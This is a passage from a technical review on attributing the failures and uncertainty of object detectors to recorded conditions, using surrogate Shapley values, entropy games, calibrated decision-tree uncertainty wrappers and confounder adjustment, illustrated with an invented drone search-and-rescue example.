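With 15 factors of two values each, the table would need 32,768 cells, and most test sets would leave many of them empty. To fill the gaps, the analyst trains a simple surrogate model to predict the vision model's failures or uncertainty from the metadata alone, then calculates Shapley values for the surrogate's predictions.

Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, did this for street scenes. Their three detectors, SSD, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, are now outdated, but the procedure still applies. The researchers trained the detectors further on part of nuScenes, a collection of drives through Boston and Singapore, and tested them on 36,000 of its other images, which contained about 126,000 labelled objects. An object counted as detected if a box of the right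 class overlapped it with an IoU of at least 0.5 and had a score of at least 0.3. SSD detected 47 per cent of the objects, Faster R-CNN 67 per cent and RetinaNet 69 per cent.

They recorded 22 items of metadata for each object, such as distance, occlusion, rain and the hour of the recording. They first looked at one item at a time. They grouped the objects by its value, ignored groups of 100 or fewer, and took the difference between the highest and lowest share of objects detected in the remaining groups.

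They then removed items that largely repeated others. For each item, they trained a separate model to predict it from the other 21. If the prediction was good, they dropped the item unless doing so clearly made the surrogate worse. "Night", for example, was redundant because they had also recorded the hour. The 15 remaining items still included related ones, such as box size and distance, so they were not fully independent, which makes Shapley values harder to interpret.

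The surrogate was a random forest, which combines the answers of many decision trees. Its predictions of whether RetinaNet would find an object were correct 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 81.4 per cent for gradient-boosted trees and 77.3 per cent for a single tree. Ponn and colleagues then used a version of SHAP for tree models, which avoids going through every set of factors.

For one pedestrian that RetinaNet detected, the forest's output was 0.600, compared with an average of 0.629. The pedestrian was close and entirely within the image, which raised the output. The pedestrian class and the fairly small bounding box lowered it. The 15 contributions added up to −0.029, so the conditions were slightly harder than average even though the detector succeeded.

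For an overall ranking, they averaged the absolute size of the Shapley values over 1,000 random objects. The table shows selected factors for RetinaNet:

| Factor | Range in share detected (percentage points) | Shapley rank among 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Box size | 88 | 3 |
| Detailed object class | 78 | 2 |
| Occlusion | 41 | 1 |
| Share cut off by the image edge | 40 | 4 |
| Distance | 37 | 5 |
| Rotation relative to the camera | 18 | 7 |
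| Hour of the recording | 11 | 10 |
| Rain | 1 | 15 |

Box size has the widest range because RetinaNet found none of the tiniest objects and almost 90 per cent of those in the best size group, but it ranks only third by Shapley value. One likely reason is that a range depends on the extreme groups, however few objects they contain, while the Shapley ranking averages over all kinds of objects. Another is that box size shares some of its effect with distance and object class. The range also tends to favour factors with many groups over yes-or-no factors such as rain, which have only two. For the drone, the range would help to find a size below which the detector fails completely, and the Shapley ranking would show which factors matter most across the recorded flights.

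A factor may rank low only because it hardly varied. Glare had a range of 1 point for RetinaNet, which Ponn and colleagues attribute to a lack of images with very strong glare. The effect of darkness also depends on the training data. RetinaNet's range for night was 11 points, half the rise that Mahin and colleagues later found in YOLOv8m's miss rate for people. Ponn and colleagues, unlike Mahin and colleagues, had fine-tuned their detectors on a dataset that includes night drives.

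### What the surrogate gets wrong

SHAP explains the forest's output, so the result applies to the detector only as far as the forest's predictions match the detector's behaviour. In its final test, the RetinaNet forest was right for 82.6 per cent of about 36,000 objects. Always predicting "detected" would have been right for 69.1 per cent, the share that RetinaNet detected. The SSD forest improved more on its baseline, with 84.8 per cent right compared with about 53 per cent for always predicting "missed".

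The forest was wrong more often about the objects RetinaNet missed, which matter most for safety. It predicted that RetinaNet would detect 3,046 of the 11,111 missed objects (27.4 per cent), while its error rate for detected objects was 12.9 per cent. When the forest is wrong about a miss, its Shapley values explain why the object should have been easy to detect. The real cause may be something nobody recorded, such as a person's clothes matching the wall behind them.

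Ponn and colleagues assume that this accuracy is high enough for the explanations to apply to the detectors. But accuracy is a poor test of that, as the drone table shows. A surrogate that reproduced all four invented miss rates exactly would predict "found" for everyone, because each rate is below 0.5. With equal numbers of people in each cell, it would be right 82.5 per cent of the time and identify no misses, yet its Shapley values of 0.15 and 0.21 would be exactly right. The service should instead check whether the surrogate's predicted probabilities match the measured miss rates in each cell.

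It should make that check on whole flights held out from the surrogate's training. Ponn and colleagues instead split the forest's data by image, with 70 per cent for training. If images taken a second apart in the same drive ended up in both the training and test sets, some test objects were near-copies of training objects, and the forest's accuracy on a new drive would be lower than its test accuracy.

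The study explains detection success, not the uncertainty the detectors report. A detected object counts the same whether its score is 0.31 or 0.99. The method also cannot explain false alarms, because a false box matches no real object and so has no recorded distance or occlusion.

### Dividing entropy

Attributing reported uncertainty requires a different value function from that of ordinary SHAP, which explains the predicted mean. Watson and colleagues give the example of an output Y that follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. Ordinary SHAP gives X all the credit and Z none, even though Z alone determines how uncertain the prediction is.

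They compare several value functions based on entropy. Write H(Y | x_S) for the entropy of the output when only the factors in S are known. The main options are

v_H(S) = H(Y | x_S)

v_H*(S) = average of H(Y | x) over the factors not in S

v_KL(S) = −D( p(Y | x) ‖ p(Y | x_S) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A cross-entropy version gives the same Shapley values as v_KL, and "information gain" is v_H with the sign reversed.

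The drone table can show how they differ. Let Y be "found" or "missed", with equal numbers of people in the four cells. For a small person at dusk, the results in bits, rounded, are:

| Value function | Light | Size | Total | What the total measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v_H | 0.129 | 0.173 | 0.302 | Entropy in this cell minus entropy with no factor known |
| v_H* | 0.155 | 0.237 | 0.392 | Entropy in this cell minus the average entropy of the cells |
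| v_KL | 0.086 | 0.116 | 0.201 | Distance between this cell's prediction and the overall one |

v_H and v_H* treat an unknown factor differently. If only dusk is known, v_H pools everyone at dusk, which gives a miss rate of 0.25 and an entropy of 0.81 bits. This entropy includes the uncertainty from not knowing the person's size. v_H* averages the entropies of the two dusk cells, 0.47 and 0.97 bits, to get 0.72 bits.

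v_KL measures how much a factor moves the prediction, whether towards certainty or away from it. For a large person by day its total is still positive, at 0.12 bits, even though the entropy is 0.34 bits below average. It is the wrong choice for asking what makes a model unsure. Watson and colleagues use v_H* in all their experiments. It is also the easiest to compute, because it needs the model's output only for complete inputs. The entropy can be the total, or the aleatoric or epistemic part from an ensemble or dropout.

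None of this requires knowing the correct answers, so the service could apply it to real searches, where nobody knows where the missing person is. But entropy doesn't distinguish a likely find from a likely miss.

Watson and colleagues tested the method on images, but only on handwritten digits. They trained networks to tell apart similar digits, such as 1 and 7, then attributed the networks' uncertainty to individual pixels. The upper loop of a 9 lowered the epistemic uncertainty, and the odd angle of an 8 raised it. They judged these results by eye.

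The tests on tables of numbers are more informative. In one, five of ten inputs determined the average of an artificial output and the other five determined how much it varied. Shapley values for the predicted variance stayed close to zero for the five inputs that affected only the average. The middle 90 per cent of these values lay between about −0.05 and 0.13, compared with −0.48 and 1.03 for the input with the widest spread. When half of the input values were missing, the method scored 0.68 at ranking relevant inputs above irrelevant ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

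Intervals like these are useful for deciding which metadata to keep recording. The method trains the model on half of the data, calculates Shapley values on the other half, and takes the range that contains the middle 90 per cent of those values. If new images come from the same distribution, the value for a new image falls within that range at least 90 per cent of the time. If the range for wind is narrow and close to zero, wind may not be worth recording, although Watson and colleagues caution that this does not prove a factor irrelevant. They consider the approach less suitable for pixels because a given pixel, unlike metadata such as sun elevation, has no stable meaning from one image to the next.

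### Explaining a predicted variance

Some networks predict a spread along with each number, as some detectors do for box coordinates. In 2025, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues, in *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, proposed simply applying an existing explanation method to the spread. Their network has one output for the mean, μ, and one for the variance, σ², and training minimises the sum over all examples of

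log σ² + (y − μ)² / σ²

where y is the correct value. A large variance makes errors cheaper but raises the first term. If the squared error under some conditions is e on average, the sum is smallest when σ² = e, so the network learns to predict how large its squared errors usually are. This covers only aleatoric uncertainty. An existing network can be extended by adding a second output and continuing the training.

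With SHAP, v(S) becomes the average predicted variance when the inputs in S are known. Iversen and colleagues also tried two methods designed for neural networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces an output back through the layers, and integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a baseline to the input. They compared all three methods with InfoSHAP, the method of Watson and colleagues, and with CLUE, which searches for a similar input with lower uncertainty.

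The main test used artificial data with 75 inputs, of which 5 determined the noise. A second test used 500,000 artificial images, each with two handwritten digits. The white digit set the average of the correct value and the grey digit set its standard deviation, so an explanation of the variance should point to the grey one. The results, with the table data averaged over 200 random cases, were:

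| Method | Noise inputs among the top five | Attribution on noise inputs | Attribution on grey digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance with SHAP | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| Variance with LRP | 97% | 47% | 94% |
| Variance with integrated gradients | 100% | 44% | 38% |
| InfoSHAP | 55% | 10% | 55% |
| CLUE | 5% | 7% | 43% |

An even spread over all 75 inputs would put 7 per cent of the attribution on the noise inputs, so CLUE did no better. Even SHAP gave 46 per cent to inputs that had no effect on the noise. An analyst who sees many small attributions should therefore not try to explain each one. Results for single cases were also less reliable than averages. When Iversen and colleagues ranked the inputs separately for each case, SHAP placed 70 per cent of the noise inputs in the top five.

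The comparison with InfoSHAP isn't entirely fair, because InfoSHAP explained a set of boosted trees while the other methods explained a neural network. Some of the gap may be because the trees learned the noise less well. On two of the real datasets, after Iversen and colleagues had added artificial noise and many extra copies of the training data, InfoSHAP found as many of the noise inputs as SHAP did.

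The image test reverses part of the ranking, with LRP far ahead of SHAP. A method that works well on metadata may therefore work poorly on pixels. The test images were simple composites of digits on an empty background, so the results give little indication of how well any of the methods would work on an image of a hillside.

### From network inputs to recorded conditions

Both InfoSHAP and the variance methods attribute uncertainty to the inputs of the model they explain, which for an image network are pixels rather than recorded conditions such as dusk. To attribute uncertainty to recorded conditions, the service can combine these methods with the surrogate of Ponn and colleagues. It calculates the detector's uncertainty for each person, trains a surrogate to predict that uncertainty from the metadata, and calculates Shapley values for the surrogate. According to Iversen and colleagues,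 Mougan and Nielsen used a similar two-step procedure in 2023 to explain the uncertainty of classical machine-learning models on shifted data.

The attribution covers only the uncertainty that the metadata can predict. The service should compare the surrogate's error on new flights with the error from always guessing the average. In the robot-car experiment of Ronan and colleagues, using the four recorded values gave only a slightly lower error than guessing the average. Shapley values for such a model would still add up to the difference between its prediction and its average prediction, but they would probably leave most of the variation in confidence unexplained. Missed people, for whom the detector draws no box, remain a problem here too.

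### The four coordinates of a box

A box has four coordinates, and their errors can depend on one another. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, extend v_H* to several dependent outputs Y₁ to Y_T. They define three versions, which differ in the entropy that they average:

marginal: H(Yₜ | x), for each output separately

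sequential: H(Yₜ | Y₁, …, Yₜ₋₁, x), for each output once the earlier ones are known

joint: H(Y₁, …, Y_T | x), for all outputs together

A factor's sequential values add up to its joint value. Subtracting the joint value from the sum of the factor's marginal values gives its cross-component term, which measures how much the factor strengthens or weakens the dependence between outputs.

If the outputs follow a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, the entropies have simple formulas:

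H(Yₜ | x) = ½ log(2πe Σₜₜ)

H(Y₁, …, Y_T | x) = ½ log((2πe)ᵀ det Σ)

In the last formula, the superscript T is the number of outputs.

Suppose the left and right edges of a box in the invented drone example each have a standard deviation of 2 pixels, both in a sharp image and in one with motion blur. Their errors are independent in the sharp image but have a correlation of 0.8 in the blurred one, because the detector estimates the person's width more precisely than their position. Blur then gets a marginal attribution of zero for both edges. The joint entropy of the two edges falls by 0.74 bits, since ½ log₂(1 − 0.8²) = −0.74, so the cross-component term is +0.74.

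Analysing each edge separately would have missed the effect of blur. The service could also misread the joint value as a sign that blur makes the detector more certain. Blur reduces the standard deviation of the width from 2.8 to 1.3 pixels, but raises that of the centre from 1.4 to 1.9. A search team needs the centre, so the service would do better to attribute the variance of the centre directly.

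The sequential version depends on the order of the outputs. Forecasts have a natural order, since noon comes after morning, but the edges of a box do not, and starting with the left edge would give different values from starting with the top. The marginal, joint and cross-component values do not depend on the order. For normal distributions, all versions ignore the mean. If a bent camera mount shifted every predicted box ten pixels to the left without changing its covariance, the mount would get an attribution of zero.

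Koenen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data, bicycle rentals and electricity use, but not on images or boxes. The artificial data had four inputs with known roles. In the case they examined, the input that affected only the correlation correctly got zero in the marginal version and had the largest cross-component effect. In the rental data, the morning temperature on one weekend day lowered the forecast's overall uncertainty and made the errors for different times of day more dependent on each other.

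The electricity test compared two forecasting models with almost the same average error, 0.127 and 0.13. Dependence between outputs accounted for a much larger share of the attributions in one model, Chronos, than in the other. But two ways of estimating the entropies gave clearly different results for Chronos, so the size of that share is uncertain.

To use the method on boxes, the service needs a detector that predicts how the coordinates vary together. If the detector predicts a separate spread for each coordinate and treats them as independent, the cross-component term is always zero. Alternatively, the service can run the detector repeatedly with dropout, as Heidecker and colleagues did, and calculate the covariance from the resulting boxes. A covariance matrix for four coordinates contains 10 separate numbers, so 10 runs would give a very rough estimate and 100 would be safer.

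## Grouping conditions by failure rate with decision trees

A Shapley value measures a factor's share of a miss rate, but setting a rule about when to fly requires a group of conditions and its failure rate. A decision tree can provide both. It sorts images into final groups, called leaves, using a series of yes-or-no questions about their metadata, such as whether the person is shorter than 30 pixels. If the tree is good, the images in a leaf have similar chances of failure.

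*Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) builds on this idea with the uncertainty wrapper, which surrounds an existing model and needs its outputs but not its internals. The "uncertainty" it attaches to an output is an upper estimate of failure probability.

### From an image to a leaf

A wrapper's scope model checks whether an input comes from the intended domain, for example by comparing a GPS position with a map. Its quality model measures factors that can degrade an image within that domain, such as rain, darkness or blur. A decision tree then uses these measurements to assign the image to a leaf.

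Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, illustrate this with a traffic-sign recogniser. At a position in New York, outside the intended region, the bound on the chance of error is 100 per cent. At a position in south-western Germany, the bound is 0.2 per cent in dry weather and 1.7 per cent in rain of 7 millimetres an hour. All three bounds are given at 99.99 per cent confidence.

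Scope can also be a matter of degree. *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning*, from Kläs's institute, Fraunhofer IESE, describes a metric that estimates scope uncertainty from a statistical distance. Suppose s is the chance that an input is outside the domain and q is the leaf's failure estimate. If every output outside the domain counts as wrong, the combined estimate is s + (1 − s) × q. With s = 0.10 and q = 0.03, the estimate is 0.127.

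To build the tree, the training algorithm compares possible splits and keeps the one that best separates failures from successes. A common measure is the Gini impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group with failure rate p. It is 0 when all outputs in the group are right or all are wrong.

For the invented drone, with equal numbers of people in the four cells, the overall miss rate of 0.175 gives an impurity of 0.289. Splitting by light produces groups with miss rates of 0.10 and 0.25 and an average impurity of 0.278. Splitting by size produces miss rates of 0.07 and 0.28 and a lower average impurity of 0.267, so the tree splits on size first.

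The rescue service knows the pixel size of its volunteers, but not of a missing person the detector overlooks. To use this tree in a real search, the service would have to enter the pixel size it expects for an adult at the drone's current height above the ground.

### An upper bound for each leaf

The leaves that look safest usually have a higher true failure rate than their rate in the training data, because the algorithm chose the splits partly from chance patterns in those images. Engineers therefore keep the tree fixed and recalculate each leaf's failure rate on separate calibration data. These data should have the mix of conditions that the engineers expect in use, because a leaf's rate is an average over all the images that fall into it.

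The wrapper then uses an upper bound instead of the rate itself. Suppose the detector makes no errors on 100 independent calibration images in one leaf. If the true failure rate were p, this would happen with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability is 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) = 0.0295

The leaf gets an estimate of 2.95 per cent, not zero. A standard method for any number of errors is the Clopper–Pearson bound. With k errors in n images, where k is less than n, the upper bound at confidence 1 − α is the value of p that solves

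Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n, and the left side is the probability of k or fewer errors. Statistical software can compute the solution directly as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. If all n outputs are wrong, the bound is 1.

With 100 independent volunteers in each cell, the invented drone results give these bounds:

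| Leaf | Misses in 100 | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Day, large | 4 | 0.089 |
| Dusk, large | 10 | 0.164 |
| Day, small | 16 | 0.233 |
| Dusk, small | 40 | 0.487 |

The 95 per cent confidence level applies to each leaf separately, so the chance that at least one of the four bounds is too low can be as high as about 19 per cent. Using 98.75 per cent confidence for each leaf would keep that chance below 5 per cent.

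A tree with more leaves describes the conditions more finely but has fewer images in each leaf, a drawback that *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) notes for a medical tree with separately calibrated leaves. The problem is worst for rare conditions. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) compares a vehicle detector's behaviour across weather conditions, but it had only 130 foggy images in one part of its data and 13 in the other, too few for more than a description. Even if the detector made no errors on 13 independent images, the 95 per cent upper bound on its error rate would be 21 per cent.

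Dependence between images is harder to notice. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built wrappers for networks that classify blood cells. Their calibration data contained 2.3 million measurements, but from only 33 blood samples. For some new samples, the resulting range for the count of one cell type was too narrow, and they suspect that dependence between measurements from the same sample was a cause. Frames from one drone flight raise the same problem.

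### The splits as an attribution

A tree attributes failures to conditions through its splits, since each split shows how much the failure rate differs between two groups. But the result depends on where the tree stops. For small people, splitting by light reduces the average impurity by 0.029. For large people, it reduces it by only 0.002. A drone tree with three leaves would therefore have these:

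- large people, with a miss rate of 0.07
- small people by day, with a rate of 0.16
- small people at dusk, with a rate of 0.40

Dusk multiplies the miss rate by 2.5 for both small and large people, but someone reading this tree could conclude that light matters only for small people. This is because Gini impurity responds to the absolute difference in miss rate, which is only 0.06 for large people.

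A tree can also split on the wrong factor when two factors are correlated. Suppose 90 per cent of the small people at dusk were on rock, 90 per cent of those by day were on grass, and terrain had no effect of its own. The miss rates would be 0.376 on rock and 0.184 on grass, a difference of 0.192. If every light label were correct, light would still separate the misses better, with a difference of 0.24. But if 20 per cent of the light labels were wrong in each direction, that difference would shrink to 0.144, and the tree would split on terrain first. A requirement based on that split would ban flights over rock even though terrain had no effect on the misses.

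Thresholds are unstable too. A tree fitted to one month's flights might split at 30 pixels and a tree fitted to the next month's at 36, even though the detector has not changed. The service can test this by refitting the tree on many random selections of whole flights and recording the range of thresholds.

*Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (2026) proposes a zone around each threshold in which the tree leaves cases undecided. It compares methods for setting the zone's width, but none of them flagged close to the number of cases that were theoretically ambiguous. Such a zone can indicate that a threshold is imprecise, but it does not estimate how many outputs near the threshold will be wrong.

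The useful factors also differ between models, even on similar data. For the blood cells, the local density of measurements improved the failure estimates for lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, but extra factors brought no improvement for two subtypes that the networks already classified very accurately. The service should therefore not assume that its tree still applies after retraining or replacing the detector.

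### Jumps at the boundaries

At dusk, with a threshold of 30 pixels, the drone's bound is 0.164 for a person 31 pixels long and 0.487 for one 29 pixels long. Both figures may be valid averages for their leaves, but the detector's real performance is unlikely to change so sharply over two pixels.

Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, tested ways to smooth these jumps. They simulated a car driving through a town and ran YOLOv3, now an old detector, on images of pedestrians up to 25 metres away. They counted a detection as correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.25, and recorded factors including distance, occlusion, fog, rain and the sun's position. They trained the trees on about 1.2 million records with evenly varied weather. Calibration and evaluation each used about 400,000 records, with weather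 drawn from ten years of observations.

They compared the ordinary tree with five alternatives, including a random forest. A fuzzy tree can send an image down two branches with a weight for each, so a pedestrian at 8.76 metres counts half towards each of two distance groups. A soft tree calculates the weights from a smooth curve. Of the other two alternatives, one averages many fuzzy trees and the other averages many soft trees.

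Their measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated failure probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). It has three components:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

Variance depends only on the detector's overall failure rate. Resolution is higher when the method better separates easy cases from hard ones. Unreliability measures the mismatch between estimated and observed failure rates, and overconfidence is the part of it caused by estimates that are too low.

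| Method | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.122 | 0.001 | less than 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.134 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Averaged soft trees | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.108 |

All five alternatives smoothed the estimates, but only the random forest improved the Brier score, by about 2 per cent. Gerber and colleagues consider the forest less attractive in many cases because it is overconfident.

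The contrast in unreliability may be partly an artefact of how it is calculated. If the calculation groups only images with exactly the same estimate, a method with smoothly varying estimates puts almost every image in its own group. The observed failure rate in such a group is 0 or 1, so even a sensible estimate of 0.3 counts as unreliable. This would explain why the soft trees' unreliability is almost equal to their total Brier score. Putting similar estimates into bins first would make the comparison fairer. The total Brier scores do not depend on the grouping, and the ordinary tree still scores better than every method except the forest.

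A sharp boundary is a minor drawback in a written flight rule, since the rule needs a threshold anyway. The jump in the estimate at that boundary matters more to an operator watching the estimate during a flight.

### Using several frames

A drone usually sees the same person in several consecutive frames. Groß, Kläs and colleagues studied a similar case in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023), using 1,307 series of German traffic-sign images taken from approaching cars. They added nine artificial defects, including rain, darkness, haze and motion blur. They used 522 series for training, 392 for calibration and 392 for testing, and cut the calibration and test series to 10 images each.

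The network misclassified 7.89 per cent of the single images. Taking the most frequent prediction so far reduced the error rate to 5.57 per cent on average and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth image.

It is harder to estimate the chance that this combined answer is wrong. Multiplying the estimates for the single images would be correct only if the errors were independent. In the experiment, multiplying them led to strong overconfidence, because a dirty lens or poor light tends to cause the same mistake in every frame.

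Groß and colleagues instead added four factors to the tree. With none of them, the Brier score for the combined answers was 0.0498. Each factor alone gave these scores:

| Added factor | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Share of answers so far that match the combined answer | 0.0370 |
| Number of different answers so far | 0.0431 |
| Summed certainty of the matching answers | 0.0457 |
| Number of images so far | 0.0498 |

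Using the share of matching answers and their summed certainty together lowered the score to 0.0356, and adding the other two factors did not improve it further.

With all four factors, the wrapper gave its lowest failure estimate, 0.72 per cent, in 65.9 per cent of cases. The stated confidence was 99.9 per cent, and each leaf had at least 200 calibration images. But these images came from only 392 original series, each repeated with 28 sets of artificial conditions. They were therefore not independent, and the real confidence is probably lower.

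The four factors describe the network's answers rather than the scene. They help at runtime but are poorly suited to writing requirements, because nobody can plan a flight on which the detector's answers will agree. They can also displace scene factors from the tree. If darkness makes the answers disagree, the algorithm may split on the disagreement and leave darkness out. For attribution, an analyst should build a separate tree using only scene, object and camera factors. The study did not test how useful darkness, rain or blur were individually, so it does not rank them.

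### Developments since the original wrapper

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023), a comparison by the wrapper's developers, found that the wrapper gave more reliable failure estimates for single outputs than conformal prediction. Conformal prediction is designed instead to produce a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *DIN SPEC 92005*, the German specification of that name, available since January 2024, uses wrappers as an example of how to meet its requirements for quantifying uncertainty.

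The closest recent relative uses fuzzy groups instead of leaves. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, learn these groups from driving data and describe each by a typical case, such as clear weather, a city street, daytime and an image contrast of 0.67. For a group of n images with an error share γ, they add a margin for sampling error:

margin = v × √(γ(1 − γ) / n)

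where v depends on the chosen confidence. If a group has no errors, γ is 0 and so is the margin, whether n is 5 or 5,000. The Clopper–Pearson bound avoids this problem, so it is the safer choice for the groups that look best.

*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) searches directly for the groups of images in which a model performs worst, instead of dividing all images into groups by condition. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred among the weak groups of two models, one of them a street-scene detector. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents a "safety wrapper" that rejects an output when a combination of uncertainty measures suggests an error. The wrapper may prevent failures, but it does not link them to conditions such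 as dusk or rain.

### Trees and Shapley values compared

Someone who writes requirements can use a leaf almost as it stands, for example "for people shorter than 30 pixels at dusk, the miss rate is at most 0.487 with 95 per cent confidence". The Shapley values for the same case, 0.15 for light and 0.21 for size, include no threshold and no bound on the miss rate. The leaf can also serve as both a test result and an estimate during operation. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), safety arguments had usually kept these two kinds of evidence separate.

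A Shapley ranking is better for seeing which factors contribute at all. It includes weak effects that a small tree leaves out, such as the effect of light on large people, which is missing from the three-leaf tree. It also tends to divide credit between correlated factors, while a tree can assign all the credit to the factor it splits on first. Neither method shows which of the correlated factors causes the failures.

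*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) combines the two by calculating a range for each Shapley value from the uncertainty of the leaf rates. The method adds hypothetical observations to the leaves and considers the extreme outcomes. For example, if a leaf has 40 misses in 100 people, adding ten more would put its miss rate between 0.36 (40/110) if none of them were missed and 0.45 (50/110) if all of them were. If two factors' ranges overlap widely, their order in the ranking may not be meaningful.

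The service could use Shapley values to choose a few factors, build a small decision tree from them, and calibrate the tree's leaves on flights not used in either step.

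## Separating factors that occur together

Conditions rarely vary independently on real flights. If most people filmed at dusk appear small and most filmed by day appear large, a simple comparison of dusk with day can't separate the effect of lighting from the effect of apparent size.

Suppose that 80 per cent of the people in the invented drone data appear large by day, but only 20 per cent at dusk. The miss rates in the four condition cells stay the same. The overall miss rates are then

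day: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.064

dusk: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.340

The gap is 0.276, and dusk seems to multiply the misses by more than five, although it multiplies them by only 2.5 for people of either size. For a fairer comparison, the rescue service can calculate both rates for the same mix of sizes. With equal numbers of large and small people, they are

day: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.10

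dusk: 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.25

The gap shrinks to 0.15, so almost half of the raw gap came from the difference in sizes. The equal mix is itself a choice, and other mixes give other gaps:

| Mix of sizes | Day | Dusk | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% large, as by day | 0.064 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| 50% large | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 20% large, as at dusk | 0.136 | 0.340 | 0.204 |

The service should use the mix of conditions it expects in real searches. If it doesn't know that mix, it can use the value in the worst cell as a limit. Patel and Jung make this argument for the share of wrong detections. An overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in each condition, so a limit that holds in every condition also holds for any mix of them. This assumes that images in operation resemble the recorded ones within each condition.

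### Confounders and mediators

Whether to adjust for size depends on why the sizes differ. Suppose the service has permission for evening flights at only one site, where tall trees force the drone to fly higher. The site then affects both the light and the size of the people in the image. It is a confounder, a common cause of the factor under study and the outcome. Adjusting for size removes the confounding that acts through size. The adjusted gap of 0.15 is the effect of dusk for an equal mix of sizes, provided the site doesn't affect the outcome in any other way, such as through its terrain.

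Suppose instead that the pilots climb at dusk because they can't see power lines. Dusk then makes people appear smaller, which leads to more misses. Size is a mediator, a factor through which another factor has its effect. The raw gap of 0.276 is the total effect of dusk under the pilots' current habits, and 0.15 is a direct effect, the part that would remain if dusk no longer changed the sizes. The recorded light, sizes and misses could be identical in both cases, so the service has to find out how the pilots chose their altitude.

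Size in the image always mediates the effect of altitude, because flying higher makes people look smaller. Suppose that 80 per cent of people appear large from a low altitude and 20 per cent from a high one, and that altitude has no other effect. At dusk, flying low would cut the miss rate from 0.34 to 0.16, and this reduction of 0.18 is the total effect of altitude. An analyst who compares high and low flights only for people of the same pixel size would find no difference in the miss rate, because altitude has no direct effect here. The analyst might then report that altitude does not matter, and the service would overlook flying lower as a way to miss fewer people.

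The direct effect of altitude is what would remain if a longer lens kept people the same size in the image as the drone climbed, such as the effect of extra mist between the camera and the person. To set a rule about flying height with the existing lens, the service needs the total effect, which also includes the effect of people appearing smaller.

Snow is a case where this distinction changes the conclusion. *Beyond the Snowflakes* (Yang and Bos, 2026) tested five car detectors that use laser ranging (LiDAR) on two collections of snowy drives. Detection improved as snowfall became heavier. In the collection with the heaviest snow, filtering out the laser points from falling snowflakes raised average precision by a mean of 6.72 per cent, so the flakes were interfering with detection. But even after filtering, detection still improved as snowfall became heavier.

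Yang and Bos found that cars returned more laser points in heavier snow. The correlation between snowfall and the average number of points per car at each level of snowfall was 0.82 in one collection and 0.73 in the other. Correlations based on averages are often stronger than those based on individual cars, so these figures probably overstate how closely snowfall and the number of points vary together. In a surrogate model trained on both factors, the number of points had a great deal of importance and snowfall had almost none.

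They call the number of points a confounder, but their explanation is that snow settles on cars, makes them slightly larger and scatters laser light back more evenly than paint does. If that snow came from the current snowfall, the number of points is a mediator, and the low importance of snowfall describes only its direct effect. If the snow fell hours earlier, the recent weather is a common cause of the snow on the cars and the snow in the air, and adjusting for the number of points makes more sense. The recorded point counts cannot show which case applies.

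### Three ways to adjust

The calculation with equal numbers of large and small people is an example of stratification. The analyst divides the data into strata, groups that are alike in the other factors, compares dusk with day within each stratum, and averages the gaps:

adjusted gap = Σ_z w(z) × [m(dusk, z) − m(day, z)]

Here z is a stratum, such as small people on rock, m is the miss rate, and the weights w(z) add up to 1. For the drone, the gap is 0.06 for large people and 0.24 for small ones. With equal weights, the average gap is 0.15.

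The simplest form of stratification keeps only one stratum. Patel and Jung compared rain with clear weather. They left out 602 frames recorded at night so that the two groups would not also differ in lighting. The rainy and clear drives still differed in location and traffic, so Patel and Jung do not claim that rain caused the changes they found.

With many factors, many strata would be empty. Wider strata, such as coarse size bins, are easier to fill but leave some confounding.

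Matching pairs each person with the most similar person from the other group instead of using fixed strata. The weights are less visible because they depend on which group the matching starts from. If the service finds a daytime partner of the same size for everyone filmed at dusk, the matched group contains 20 per cent large people and the gap is 0.204. If it starts from the people filmed by day, the gap is 0.096. Both results are correct for their starting groups, so the analyst should say which group was used.

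Regression adjustment uses a formula instead of groups or pairs. A simple one is

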